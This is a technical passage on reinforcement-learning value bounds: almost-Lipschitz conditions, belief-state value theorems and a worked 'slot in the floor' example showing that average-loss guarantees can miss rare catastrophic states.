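The constant may grow as the tolerance shrinks. Vanderbei (1997), in *Extension of Piyavskii's Algorithm to Continuous Global Optimization*, proves that a function on a convex domain is almost Lipschitz if and only if it is uniformly continuous, a result from his unpublished 1991 report. Uniform continuity means that for each ε > 0 there is a single δ > 0 such that any two inputs less than δ apart have outputs less than ε apart.

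Uniform continuity implies the inequality. A straight path from y to x, divided into steps of δ/2 with a shorter last step, has at most 2d/δ + 1 steps, and each step changes f by less than ε. The total change is therefore at most (2ε/δ)d + ε, so K(ε) = 2ε/δ works. A jump of size J breaks the condition for every ε below J, because K·d vanishes as the two points approach each other. The condition therefore allows f to be infinitely steep but not to jump.

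How fast K(ε) grows as ε shrinks depends on the function. For √x, Vanderbei's formula gives 1/(4ε), so a tolerance of 0.01 requires a constant of 25. For 1/log x near zero, which isn't even Hölder continuous, the constant is about 90 at a tolerance of 0.1 and about 470,000 at 0.05.

Vanderbei wanted to find the maximum of a function from samples. One sample at y limits f everywhere else to within K(ε)|x − y| + ε of f(y), and the same step could extend a trusted domain to model errors that aren't Lipschitz. Averaging the inequality over a transport plan also gives a transfer bound:

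$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_P V-\mathbb{E}_Q V\Big|\le K(\varepsilon)\,W+\varepsilon$$

For V = √x, the best choice of ε reduces the right side to √W, which matches the Hölder bound and equals 0.1 for an error of 1 cm. The recursion multiplies this by γ/(1 − γ), so the value gap is at most 9.9 at γ = 0.99.

### Values of beliefs

An agent that can't observe the whole state can keep a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and update it after each observation. *The Wasserstein Believer* trains a latent model and a network that updates beliefs over latent states, using the true state during training only. Its theorem on representation quality concerns two histories h₁ and h₂ of actions and observations, which the network turns into beliefs b₁ and b₂. For every ε there is a K such that their values under the latent model's optimal policy satisfy

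$$|V(h_1)-V(h_2)|\le K\,W(b_1,b_2)+\varepsilon+\ell\left(\frac{1}{H(h_1)}+\frac{1}{H(h_2)}\right)$$

where ℓ combines the model's losses and H(h) is the long-run probability of the history h.

The proof shows that the optimal value is an almost Lipschitz function of the belief when there are finitely many states, actions and observations. Value iteration can start from a function made of finitely many linear pieces, and each round preserves that form. After enough rounds, the result is within ε/2 of the optimal value everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant is the slope of its steepest piece. A smaller ε takes more rounds, and the argument does not rule out a steeper slope.

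A different argument removes the tolerance. For any fixed plan for responding to future observations, the value from a belief is the average of the plan's values from the individual states, weighted by the belief. With rewards between −½ and ½ and γ = 0.99, the values from two states differ by at most 100, so the plan's value is 100-Lipschitz in total variation distance. The optimal value is the maximum over all plans, and taking a maximum doesn't increase the constant, so the optimal value of a finite model is Lipschitz in the ordinary sense.

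The factors 1/H(h) are a bigger problem. If each observation is as unpredictable as a coin flip, any particular history of 20 observations has a probability below one in a million, and the theorem multiplies the losses by more than two million. In a version of the game Space Invaders with hidden information, a two-dimensional map of the learned beliefs put beliefs with similar values close together, which is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test the size of the bound.

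### From single states to visited pairs

Gelada and colleagues' bound for two particular states has the same kind of factor, because it divides by the share of time the policy spends in each. If the cart's long-run position is spread evenly over 10 m, that share is one ten-millionth for a given micrometre and zero for an exact position, where the bound is undefined.

An average loss can't limit the error at a single exact position, because changing the real value only there would leave every average over positions the same.

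In Theorem 4 of *Deep SPI*, the two states are therefore a random pair from the states that the old policy visits. Let G be the limit on the average gap between real and latent values over those states, as derived earlier for a new policy near the old one. The proof has three steps:

1. By Markov's inequality, at most a share 2G/ε of visited states have a gap above ε/2.
2. For a random pair, the probability that at least one state has such a gap is at most δ = 4G/ε. The two states need not be independent, so they can come from the same run.
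3. For every other pair, replacing the real values with the latent ones costs at most ε/2 per state, and the latent values differ by at most K_V times the distance between the encodings.

The real values of such a pair therefore differ by at most K_V·d(φ(s₁), φ(s₂)) + ε. The printed theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds "for all" pairs of states, but its proof supports the bound only for pairs within a set that contains at least a share 1 − δ/2 of the visits. The bound can fail when either state is outside that set.

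Delgrange and colleagues call the property almost Lipschitz, but it differs from Vanderbei's. In their version, K_V stays fixed as ε shrinks, and the share of exceptions grows instead. The real value function may even be discontinuous, provided the affected states are rarely visited. The latent value function must still be Lipschitz, and K_P must be below 1/γ.

### A slot in the floor

A rare disaster shows how these conditions differ. Suppose the cart parks once per episode, at a uniformly random position on the 10 m track. Parking has zero cost unless the cart stops in a slot between 5.000 m and 5.001 m, where it falls through the floor at a cost of 10,000. This happens once in 10,000 episodes on average, so the expected cost per episode is 1. A model that omits the slot predicts zero cost everywhere.

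| Guarantee | Result | Does it cover the slot? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward loss | Loss of 10,000 | Yes, if somebody measures the loss inside the slot |
| Piecewise Lipschitz, with a model that includes the slot and W = 0.1 mm | Expected cost wrong by at most 91 | Yes |
| Almost Lipschitz value function | No K for any ε below 10,000 | No |
| Average gap over visited states | 1 | Only as part of the average |
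| Average gap divided by the probability of the slot | 1/0.0001 = 10,000 | Yes, and exactly |
| Theorem 4 with ε = 100 | Holds for at least 96% of pairs | No, the slot is among the exceptions |

With r = 2 cm, the piecewise bound is 91 times the expected cost, but most of that is unavoidable. A real distribution 0.1 mm from the model's, on average, could move into the slot all the carts that stop within about 3 cm of it, which would add a cost of about 63 per episode. The bound also requires the model to include the slot. If the model omits it, its value function has no jump there, and the reward loss has to account for the whole error.

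Neither of the other weaker conditions helps much. If the slot had sloping sides, the value function would be continuous and hence almost Lipschitz, but with sides 0.1 mm wide, K(ε) would be about 100 million at ε = 1. A trusted domain covers the slot only if the assumed constant of the model's error allows for such steep sides. Noise does smooth the cost. If the cart's stopping position has a Gaussian scatter of 10 cm around its target, the expected cost is a smooth function of the target and never exceeds 40.

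Dividing by probability works because the slot counts as one region with positive probability. In general, this bounds only the average gap within a region, but the gap is the same throughout the slot, so the bound holds at every position in it.

The average gap of 1 is correct, and it is enough for an engineer who cares only about expected cost. As a safety guarantee, it has three weaknesses. First, it doesn't limit what happens in any one episode, and a cart that parks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of falling at least once. Second, it is hard to estimate. In 1,000 test episodes, there is a 90% chance that no cart stops in the slot, which gives a measured gap of 0. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible costs, requires about 150 million episodes to establish the average to within 1 at 95% confidence. Third, the average is weighted by the old policy's visits. A new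 policy that always aimed precisely for 5 m would fall through the floor far more often than one would estimate from the data.

Delgrange and colleagues give a simpler version of their maze in which the disaster depends on the action too. The encoder merges a common state with one that the agent reaches with small probability p. One action earns 2 in the common state and loses 2/p in the rare one. With p = 0.001, always choosing that action earns 2 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 2,000 in the other, for an average of −0.002.

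Suppose the old policy tries this action once in 100,000 visits, and the model predicts a reward of 2 in both states. The prediction is off by 2,002 in the rare state, but the combination occurs only once in 100 million visits, so it adds just 0.00002 to the average reward loss. An agent that trusted the model could switch to the action entirely. The limit on the importance ratio prevents an immediate switch, since at γ = 0.99 it takes more than 1,100 updates to go from choosing the action once in 100,000 visits to always choosing it.

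The loss has to be measured again before each update, and its true value grows in proportion to how often the policy takes the action. When the policy takes the action 1% of the time, this error causes a true reward loss of 0.02, but the disaster still occurs only once in 100,000 visits, so a batch of 10,000 visits has a 90% chance of containing no disasters.
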